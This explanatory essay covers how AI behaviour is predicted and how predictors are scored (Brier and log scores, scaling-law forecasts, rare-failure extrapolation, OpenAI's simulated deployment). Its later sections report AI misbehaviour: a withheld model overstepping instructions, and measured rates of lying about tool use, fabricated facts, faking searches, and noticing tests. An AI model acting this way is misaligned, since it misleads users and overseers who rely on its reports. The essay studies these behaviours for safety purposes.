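# Who Should Predict How AI Systems and Their Surroundings Will Behave, and How to Judge the Predictors

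## What is predicted about AI, and who could do the predicting

Predicting an AI system's behaviour means stating in advance how well or how safely it will perform in some use. Companies, customers and governments need such predictions because they must decide whether to train, release, buy or permit a system before they have seen it at work. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that it would hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had been aiming for an October launch, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and for how it tells users about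 its work. The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes the company as weighing that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

Jain spoke of test results and did not call them a forecast. But a bad result in a company's own tests is a reason to withhold a model only if the tests indicate how the model would behave when customers use it. Inferring that behavior from test results is a prediction.

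Four terms help describe such a case. An AI ecosystem is one or more AI systems together with their users and the tasks those users give them; it can be as small as one person's query to a chatbot or as large as the whole field. A validity indicator is the measurable outcome that somebody wants to know in advance, such as a correct answer, a safe response, hours of work saved or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). A predictor is any person, organisation or program that states in advance what the indicator will be. Lead time is the time between the prediction and the outcome. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the ecosystem was the model with its future customers and their work. One validity indicator was how often the model would overstep what a customer had authorised. OpenAI's staff were the predictor, and the lead time was probably a matter of weeks.

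The first two terms come from *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026), which tries to establish the prediction of such indicators as its own research area. Its term for lead time is "prediction horizon", which is easy to confuse with "time horizon", the term that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, uses for the length of task a model can complete.

### Six cars with the same average

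Zhou and colleagues use six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, to explain what they want from a prediction. Each car succeeds on 62.5% of its trips, and the cars differ only in which trips fail. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a logistic function (a curve that turns a number into a probability) of that one variable gives a good estimate of its chance of success on any trip. Car B's failures depend on fog in the same way. Predicting failures for cars C and D requires both variables. No simple function of bends and fog captures a pattern in the failures of E and F, and there may be no pattern.

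These cars look the same in an evaluation that reports only averages, but their owners would soon notice the difference. The owner of car A can check the map and use the car only on straight roads. The owner of car E, who knows only the weather and the route, can do little better than assume a 37.5% chance of failure on every trip. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a predictor expects a system to work its "validity envelope", and they point out that even an unreliable system can be useful if its envelope is known. A human driver who is supposed to take over in difficult conditions also needs to know beforehand which conditions those are. Predictability matters in law too, because liability often depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the harm. Zhou and colleagues would ask whether the harm could have been predicted by any available and diligent method, not only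 whether the designers foresaw it.

The example makes prediction look easier than it is, because the reader already knows to look at bends and fog. With a real system, someone has to discover which variables matter, and failures that look random to one predictor may look orderly to another with better data. Zhou and colleagues therefore define predictability relative to a given family of predictors with a limited budget, and measure it by the lowest error that any member of the family can reach.

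Zhou and colleagues also argue that, all else being equal, people should prefer the more predictable system, and the six cars illustrate this well. But the cars don't support their further claim that the field should put predictability ahead of performance. All six perform equally, so the example cannot show how much performance is worth giving up. Zhou and colleagues recognize the difficulty with their claim, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. They mention a competition for navigation agents in which Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and they suggest that Juohmaru "could" be the better choice. Whether it is depends on how bad an unexpected failure would be for the user.

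A second invented example, a language model that routes consumer complaints to one of five departments, further shows how predictability differs from accuracy. A router that is always right and a router that is always wrong both score 1.00 for predictability. Zhou and colleagues give a router that picks departments at random a predictability of 0.20, the same as its accuracy. That figure does not fit their definition of predictability, which is the rate at which the best predictor correctly predicts whether the router will be right. A predictor that always answered "wrong" would be correct on 80% of the complaints. The distinction between predictability and accuracy still holds despite this error, but the example also shows that a predictor can score well merely by always predicting failure for a system that usually fails.

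Nobody in these examples tries to predict everything the system does. A passenger wants to know whether the car will arrive safely, not every lane change it will make. A user who asks for a wedding invitation or a magazine illustration wants to be surprised by the output but also wants some assurance that it will be good. Outcomes are also easier to predict than behaviour, because much of the behaviour depends on things that no method could foresee, such as the movements of other drivers. Some of this irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty remains in the outcome too. The rest of the uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from missing information or weak methods and a better predictor can reduce it.

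### Three levels of question

The narrowest question is whether a particular system will get a particular task right. A team led by the University of Cambridge published a method for answering it, called ADeLe, in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), ADeLe rates a task on 18 dimensions, including how much attention and reasoning it demands and how unusual it is. Once a model has attempted enough rated tasks, the researchers use the results to build a profile of its abilities and predict whether it will succeed on a task it has not attempted. A firm could use such predictions to send each job to the cheapest model likely to do it correctly, or to keep the job for a person.

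People may also want to predict how a whole model will score, or how it will behave once the public has it. Because training is extremely expensive, a company may want to predict the score before the model exists, and must then rely on quantities such as the planned computing power, the amount of training data and the size of the model. Questions about behaviour usually come later, shortly before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to answer them. Staff take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one. They then count how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. They use this rate as their prediction for the rate after release, and later check it by making the same count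 on real traffic.

The technical paper on this method also shows that a prediction made "in advance" may come before a model's release or only before the predictors see the outcome. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) fixed their predictions for one model, GPT-5.4, before they looked at the real rates, but they used a version of their software that included a change made after the model's release. These predictions can help show whether the method works, but they came too late to help anyone who had to decide about GPT-5.4 at the time.

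The broadest question is where the whole field will stand in a few years. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post that collects such forecasts, quotes Anthropic, another leading developer, as expecting "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines and can reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or weeks. Governments and investors plan around statements like this one. This prediction is much harder to settle than one about a single task, because people can disagree for a long time about whether a system matches a Nobel laureate and in how many disciplines it has to.

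Lead time tends to grow from level to level, though not strictly. An earlier version of Zhou and colleagues' paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives a lead time for each of ten examples. The lead time is close to zero when software predicts whether a chatbot's reply to a prompt will be safe. It is long for predictions of the accuracy of a language model that has not yet been trained. It is also long for predictions of how many hours a coding assistant will save a software firm over six months, although that assistant already exists.

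The levels also differ in how many outcomes a predictor can learn from. Someone who predicts single answers can check thousands of predictions in a day. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but these came from only four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A forecast about the whole field may have a single outcome, years away. A good record at one level is therefore weak evidence about another. However, someone who can predict the result of each task can average those predictions to forecast overall performance, while a forecast of the average does not show which tasks will fail.

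### Predicting before the run, checking after it

Zhou and colleagues distinguish anticipative predictors, which work before the system runs, from reactive ones, which judge its output before anyone relies on it. For example, a student might not ask a chatbot for help with homework because they expect it to do badly, which is anticipative, or might ask, check the answer and throw it away, which is reactive. Companies use both kinds. Some filters inspect the user's prompt and refuse it if the reply is likely to break the rules, and others inspect the reply.

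Checking what a system has done is easier than predicting what it will do, especially for safety, because the checker has more information. But checking requires running the system every time, and for some uses it comes too late. An AI agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf) may have already deleted the files or sent the message before anyone can check. To find out whether an agent will do something harmful while carrying out a command, someone has to predict its behavior before it starts.

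Tests on an unreleased model involve both grading and prediction. Testers grade the model's outputs much as a filter would, but they do so to predict how the model will behave in future conversations, which grading alone cannot establish. By replaying conversations, OpenAI tries to make the test similar enough to later use that the results also apply there.

### Who makes the prediction

Zhou and colleagues name three kinds of predictor. The first is humans, whether individual users guessing at a chatbot's next mistake or experts answering a questionnaire about the coming decade. The second is the AI system itself, which can estimate its own chance of success, for instance through the probabilities it attaches to its answers. The third is an external model, which is either trained on the system's past results or, if it is a language model, prompted for a prediction. Zhou and colleagues consider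 self-estimation "generally less versatile" than a separate predictor, human or machine. Still, they list "who should make the predictions" among the field's open methodological questions, and they expect the answer to depend on the domain.

This division sorts predictors by what they are and leaves out whom they work for. OpenAI's safety staff and a panel of outside forecasters are both "humans", but the staff can read internal test results, and their employer gives up a launch if those results are bad. An outside evaluator has no launch at stake but sees only what the developer allows. The panel may have no access at all. OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to realistic conversations than external auditors do, because user data is private.

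An external model's predictions depend partly on what data its owner has. A developer can fit a model to its private logs, while a university group may have only public benchmark results, so their models will contain different information even if the mathematics is identical. Universities can also have ties to the industry. *Predictable artificial intelligence* discloses that an OpenAI grant supports the research of its corresponding author, José Hernández-Orallo. Some people inside the companies want more outside scrutiny. PYMNTS reports that 22 scientists and other experts, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, have called on policymakers to place auditors in the leading AI companies.

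Once institutions enter the picture, there are five candidates for the job:

- Developers train the systems, and their staff can draw on internal tests, training records and logs of real use.
- Independent evaluators, such as METR and government institutes, test systems from outside the company with whatever access they can get.
- Fitted models are statistical models whose parameters somebody estimates from past test results in order to predict new ones; one type, the assessor, gives the probability that a given system will succeed on a given task before anyone runs it.
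- Human experts and forecasters rely mostly on published information and their own judgement, and they include superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.
- AI systems can predict their own success, the results of other AI systems, or events in the wider world.

Zhou and colleagues count a language model as an external model when it predicts another model's results from a prompt. It belongs more naturally with the AI systems, since nobody has fitted it to those test results.

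Candidate predictors often work together. In OpenAI's simulation, staff chose the kinds of misbehaviour to look for, the unreleased model wrote the replies, and an older OpenAI model graded them. OpenAI is still the predictor, because it published the predicted rates as its own and is responsible for them if they turn out wrong.

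## How a predictor's accuracy is scored

Comparing the five candidates requires measuring how wrong their predictions were. A yes-or-no prediction is easy to score, but the most useful predictions are probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show whether "70%" was right. Meteorologists faced this problem long before anyone had to predict an AI system, and the methods they and statisticians developed also work for AI.

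To illustrate these methods, suppose an AI system attempts ten tasks and succeeds on six. Beforehand, Anna and Ben each estimate its chance of success on every task. Anna knows only the system's usual success rate, so she says 60% every time. Ben has learned something about which tasks suit the system, so he says 90% for five tasks and 30% for the other five. The system succeeds on all of the first five and one of the second five.

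| Tasks | Result | Anna says | Anna's penalty per task | Ben says | Ben's penalty per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | success | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 6 | success | 60% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.49 |
| 7 to 10 | failure | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |

### Why honesty pays

The penalties in the table come from the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

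Brier penalty = (p − v)²

Here p is the stated probability of success, and v is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecaster's score is the average penalty, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Anna's score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Ben's is (5 × 0.01 + 0.49 + 4 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.09.

Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. If Ben believes that a task has probability q of success but states p, the penalty he should expect is

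q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when the probability he states, p, equals the one he believes, q. If he believes 70%, his expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%. A scoring rule is proper if no other statement has a lower expected penalty than stating his actual belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a higher expected penalty.

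Some rules that look just as sensible fail this test. Under the linear score, a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by saying so, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

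Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier as the first to look for a scoring rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs, in 1950. John McCarthy stated the general definition of such rules in 1956. The argument that these rules reward honesty assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome, but an AI developer often can.

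The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −log p after a success and −log(1 − p) after a failure. With natural logarithms, Anna scores 0.67 and Ben 0.32, so Ben still ranks ahead. The two rules differ most on extreme forecasts, because the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as a forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

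This can change who wins. A third hypothetical forecaster, Carla, sorts the tasks exactly as Ben does but says 99.9% and 0.1% where he says 90% and 30%. Her Brier score is 0.10, far better than Anna's 0.24. Her logarithmic score is 0.69, slightly worse than Anna's, because the penalty for her one wrong forecast (task 6) is almost 7 points. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data, so whoever runs a comparison has to choose a rule that suits its purpose. The logarithmic score seems the better choice where a claim of near-certainty might lead someone to drop a safeguard. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

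Readers also need to check which version of a score a publication uses. Gneiting and Raftery treat higher scores as better, so their Brier score is negative. They also add the squared errors for "success" and "failure", which doubles the score's size for a yes-or-no question. Ben's 0.09 would be −0.18 in their version.

### How low the score can go

Zhou and colleagues use proper scoring rules to put a number on predictability, which they define relative to a family of predictors F with a budget b (a limit on data, computing power or the number of variables). The unpredictability Q of an AI ecosystem is the lowest expected score within that family:

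Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

The history H consists of the tasks, systems and users up to now, and the earlier outputs and results. Given H, the predictor p̂ assigns probabilities to the possible values of the validity indicator V, which then takes the value v. S is a proper scoring rule for which lower scores are better, and E is the average over everything that might happen.

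Suppose the ten tasks are a fair sample of the system's future work. If each predictor in the family must give one number for all tasks, none can beat Anna, and Q is 0.24. If predictors can choose a separate number for each of Ben's two groups, the best choices are 100% and 20%, and Q falls to 0.08. A predictor that had memorised the ten results would score 0 on them, but this would not lower Q, because Q is an expected score on new cases.

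Q can stay above zero however good the predictors are. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible prediction is 70%, which gets an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, or an average logarithmic score of 0.61. The 0.21 is the term q(1 − q) from the argument for honesty. Q has to be zero only if nothing is left to chance and the family includes every computable function, and even then finding the perfect predictor may be impossible in practice.

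Nobody can observe Q directly for a real system. A researcher can only report the best score reached so far, which is an upper bound on Q.

### Skill, calibration and discrimination

Ben's score of 0.09 is hard to interpret without a baseline, a simple prediction that any serious predictor ought to beat. The natural baseline here is Anna's constant 60%, which scores 0.24. Ben's skill is the share of that error he removes, 1 − 0.09/0.24 = 0.625, or 62.5%. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who does worse than the baseline has negative skill.

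Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this kind are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. The outcomes affect the baseline's score as well as the forecaster's, so a forecaster can gain a little by reporting something other than their true belief. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. An examiner can also remove it by using earlier results to fix the baseline's score in advance.

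Skill does not show what Ben does well and what he does badly. For that, forecasters split the Brier score into three parts:

score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

0.09 = 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.24

Uncertainty depends only on the system's overall success rate, and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability Ben gave and how often the system then succeeded. It succeeded on 100% of the tasks he put at 90% and on 20% of those he put at 30%, so both gaps are 0.1 and his calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the squared distance between each group's success rate and the overall rate of 60%. Both distances are 0.4, so his resolution is 0.4² = 0.16. Anna's calibration is perfect, with an error of zero, but her resolution is also zero, so her predictions don't help anyone decide which tasks to keep away from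 the system.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to calculate the same numbers. Replacing Ben's two probabilities with the rates that actually occurred, 100% and 20%, lowers his score from 0.09 to 0.08. His calibration error is that difference, 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01. His resolution is the difference between the baseline's score and his corrected score, 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16.

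The split is useful for choosing a predictor because poor resolution is a more serious fault than poor calibration. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle, but cannot improve resolution. Someone with a record of Ben's predictions can learn to read his 90% as something higher. No such correction would make Anna's predictions as informative as Ben's, because she has no information about the individual tasks. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the split to proper scores in general and proves that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves the resolution term. If a developer's inside access helps with prediction, it should improve the resolution of the developer's predictions.

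Another common score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only discrimination. One way to compute it is to pair each success with each failure and find the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher probability, counting each tie as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Ben has 20 in the right order and 4 ties, so his AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. Anna's pairs are all ties, so her AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

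AUROC doesn't measure calibration, as Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) note in *PredictaBoard*, which describes a benchmark for language models and the assessors that predict their results. If Ben divided all his probabilities by ten to give 9% and 3%, his AUROC would still be 0.92, but his Brier score would rise to 0.51, more than twice Anna's.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also use Winkler's score, which makes it easier to compare predictors of different systems. The plain Brier score is unsuitable for this because a forecaster who always states the average success rate c scores c(1 − c), which is 0.24 for a system that succeeds 60% of the time but 0.0475 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. Winkler's score takes the improvement over the average on each task, (c − v)² − (p − v)², and divides it by (1 − c)² if p is above c and by c² otherwise. The mean is 1 for a perfect predictor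 and 0 for one who always states the average, whatever the average is. Ben gets 0.94 on each of the first five tasks, −0.92 on task 6 and 0.75 on each failure, for a mean of 0.68.

### Accepting only some of the tasks

The system's owner can use the predictions to decide which tasks to give the system. If she gives it only the five tasks that Ben put at 90%, it makes no errors, whereas it would make four if it did all ten. A person then has to do the other five, including one that the system would have got right. Anna gave every task the same probability, so the owner can use her predictions only to accept all the tasks or none.

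An accuracy-rejection curve shows this trade-off for every threshold. The horizontal axis gives the share of tasks that the owner rejects, and the vertical axis gives the system's accuracy on the rest. Ben's curve starts at 60% with nothing rejected and reaches 100% with half the tasks rejected. The predictably valid region is the largest share of tasks that the owner can accept while keeping the error rate within a chosen tolerance. At a tolerance of 20%, the owner can accept half the tasks with Ben's help and none with Anna's. Pacchiardi and colleagues report the predictably valid region at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, and use the area under the curve to summarise all tolerances.

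The curve depends only on the order in which a predictor ranks the tasks, so Ben's curve would be the same if he had predicted 9% and 3%. But an owner who had decided beforehand to accept every task above 80% would then have rejected all ten. Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of a validity envelope guards against this. It is the largest set of cases in which the predicted success rate reaches a chosen level and the predictor's error stays below a chosen limit. With a level of 90% and a limit of 0.05, Ben's first five tasks qualify, since his Brier score on them is 0.01.

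Judging the system together with its predictor also prevents a system that always fails from ranking well. A predictor who gives such a system a 0% chance of success every time gets a perfect Brier score, so ranking entries by the predictor's score alone would put this useless system at the top. On an accuracy-rejection curve, it does as badly as possible, because its accuracy is zero at every rejection rate below 100% and its predictably valid region is empty.

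Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore score each language model and its assessor as a pair. In their illustration, System A answers 66% of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B answers 50% correctly, but its assessor scores 0.029. At low error tolerances, the pair with System B is better because its owner can accept more questions without exceeding the tolerance. An owner who has to answer every question would do better with System A. Even for owners who can reject questions, the better pair may depend on how much error they tolerate. The benchmark's results include two pairs whose order changes with the tolerance.

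### What a single score leaves out

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. By always forecasting 95%, someone who knows nothing about individual tasks can score 0.0475 on a system that succeeds 95% of the time, which looks much better than Ben's 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations, since some weather is harder to forecast. Winkler's score corrects for the success rate but not for how hard it is to predict which tasks the system will succeed at. A developer who predicts how its chatbot will handle routine requests and a panel that predicts next year's breakthroughs cannot be ranked by their raw scores.

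The number of questions matters too. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that a split computed from a sample overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. For example, if Ben had given each task a slightly different probability, every group would contain one task, and replacing his predictions with the observed rates would produce a perfect score of 0. Even five successes out of five are weak evidence, because a system with a true success rate of 70% on such tasks would achieve that about one time in six. The evidence is weaker still if the five tasks are variants of one arithmetic problem, because the system will probably solve all of them or none, and the score would then count one correct prediction five times.

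For safety decisions, the most serious omission from an accuracy score is probably how much worse one error is than another. Suppose the true chance that a model will leak private data in a particular use is 20%. Forecasts of 10% and 30% have the same expected Brier score, but a company that tolerates a risk of up to 15% would release the model on the first forecast and hold it back on the second. Gneiting and Raftery describe how every proper score for yes-or-no questions implicitly weights users by their cost-loss ratio, which measures how bad one wrong decision is relative to the other. The Brier score weights all ratios equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to users for whom one mistake is far worse than the other.

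In the ten-task example, the value of Ben's better score depends on the cost of a failure. If a failure costs five times as much as giving the task to a person, an owner who relies on Anna gives all ten tasks to people, at a cost of 10 units, while one who relies on Ben gives people only five, at a cost of 5. If a failure costs only 1.2 times as much, both owners let the system try everything, so Ben's better score saves them nothing. Waghmare and Ziegel mention proper scoring rules tailored to a user's costs. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered cost-based measures for their benchmark, but these need cost figures for each application, which makes them awkward for a standard test.

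A forecaster can badly misjudge the chance of a rare disaster with little effect on their average score. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the forecaster says 1 in 10,000, the expected Brier score worsens by less than one millionth. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a related limit for forecasts of quantities such as rainfall or losses, where two forecasts can have almost the same expected score yet treat the extremes differently. A good record on everyday failures is therefore poor evidence of good judgement about catastrophes.

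Finally, skill depends heavily on the baseline. Zhou and colleagues report Brier scores for predictions of success in the navigation competition in which Sparklemotion and Juohmaru took part. A fitted model that used the features of each task and the identity of the agent scored 0.148. Its skill is 0.67 against always predicting the more common result (Brier score 0.453), 0.40 against using the success rate of all agents together (0.248), and only 0.16 against using each agent's own success rate (0.176). The last comparison is the most informative, because anyone with the earlier test results could have made the simpler prediction. For a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, the matching baseline is the continuation of the present trend.

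## The case for the developers

Before a large training run, outsiders have no model to test, so the first predictions have to come from the company planning the run. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers what the company needs to know for a given amount of computation: which settings to train with, how large to make the model and its training data, and how well the trained model will perform.

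Only the developer has good evidence on these questions. It knows the training data and the planned computing power, and it can train small trial models by the same method and test unfinished versions of the large model (checkpoints). Outsiders may learn very little of this even afterwards. Even a skilled reader could not have made OpenAI's forecasts from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The report gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, for reasons of competition and safety, and its graphs show computing power only as a fraction of what GPT-4 used.

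### From small training runs to a large one

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average logarithmic penalty on those predictions, the same penalty that forecasters use. Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers spend more computing power, and OpenAI described the fall with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the company used. The numbers a and b determine how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows, and b is negative.

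Suppose a developer trains three small models with a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power planned for a large one, and gets losses of 2.99, 2.58 and 2.26. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.41 and the second by 0.32, about four-fifths as much. If each of the four tenfold increases left before the large model lowers the loss by four-fifths as much as the one before, the reductions will be 0.26, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.13, and the large model's loss will be about 1.50. These losses fit the formula L = 0.5C^(−0.1) + 1, where C is the fraction of the large model's computing power. A developer who assumed that every tenfold increase would keep lowering the loss by 0.32 would predict 0.98, but the formula gives a loss above 1 for any amount of computing power. The prediction therefore depends on the choice of curve as well as on the data.

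OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss very closely by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

Few customers care about loss, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using small models trained with up to a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems would shrink as a power of C. The logarithm makes slow progress visible. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 1,000 attempts to once in 100, it still nearly always fails, but its −log(pass rate) drops by a third. However, the method needs at least one success from every small model, and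 OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions did well on five groups, but GPT-4 scored below the prediction on the easiest one. OpenAI published a graph for only one group and gave no error figures, so readers can't check the results for the others.

Access to small models helps less when the trend changes direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. A gambler who risks $100 on a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad bet even if he wins. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the worked examples the model sees first, good bets win and bad bets lose, so it can wrongly learn to judge a bet by its result. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, and a forecaster who extended that trend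 would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did much better. OpenAI listed this among the capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from the size of a training run. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probabilities of the wrong options. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than every wrong one, so a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

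Reinforcement learning has since made extrapolation harder. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success, so the material the model learns from changes as the model does. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). The researchers developed a training recipe and used the early part of a run to closely predict its progress up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Some choices in a recipe changed how good the model could eventually become, while others mostly changed how quickly it reached that level.

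A later experiment shows how easily this kind of forecast can go wrong. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the computing power. One curve kept rising at a steady rate with each doubling of computing power, and the other levelled off. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, but after that the rising curve increasingly overstated the results. Predictions for mathematics, which the models had trained on, were more accurate than those for coding and planning. These forecasts extrapolated by a factor of about two in computing power, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of 10,000. A developer's record of forecasting the results of pretraining is therefore weak evidence of how well it can forecast those of reinforcement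 learning.

### Rare failures

After building a model, a developer wants to know how it will behave with millions of users. A safety test may contain a thousand queries, while the public sends billions a day, so a failure that never appears in the test may still happen often after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from the small test alone in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic.

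They started from the fact that a model can give different replies to the same query. A query that gets a refusal today has some small probability of getting a harmful answer tomorrow, and the developer can estimate that probability by asking many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer. The worst queries matter most. If p is the probability of a harmful reply to a query, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score

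ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that, among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

In practice, the exponent of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10^−8 probability of producing a harmful reply, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The exponent has fallen to three-quarters of its size, so the forecast for the worst in 10,000 is 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, and for the worst in 100,000 it is about 1 in 2,400. The total risk can be large even if no single query is especially risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 86%.

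Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the settings they tried, the method's average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method, and it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a company deciding whether a risk is tolerable, but without such a method, a test in which nothing went wrong would give the company no estimate at all.

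Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, a probability that takes little computation to find. In a smaller trial, the target was more realistic: any reply containing a key piece of the instructions. There, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. All the deployments were simulated, and the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and Jones and colleagues did not study how that would affect the forecasts.

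### Common failures

OpenAI's simulated deployment, in which a new model answers old conversations, is better suited to failures that happen often. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For the failures it did measure, half the predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones. This result is less impressive when compared with the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

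Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this baseline for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If it had no real advantage, chance alone would produce a result at least as good 66% of the time. Their original forecasts, which they filed before the model's release, did no better. Four of the categories show how mixed the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

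| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Signs of noticing a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of change wrong. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

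The developers emphasise the behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, since these matter most for a release decision. In 8 of 11 such categories, the simulation's prediction was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. For banned content such as hate speech, it also predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such changes over three successive releases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 right. These are good results, but nobody can pick out those categories before release, because they are chosen by how much their rates changed afterwards. A decision-maker would know only where the simulation predicts a large change. By the published figures, it predicted a change of at least half for GPT-5.4 in eight categories, and its prediction was closer than the old rate in four of them.

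OpenAI has not yet shown that its simulation forecasts rates better than copying the previous ones would. But copying them also requires the company's private logs. Those logs make the simulation more accurate, too. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents public conversations as a way for outsiders to use the method. To use it before a release, outsiders would also need access to the new model, which both versions of the test assumed.

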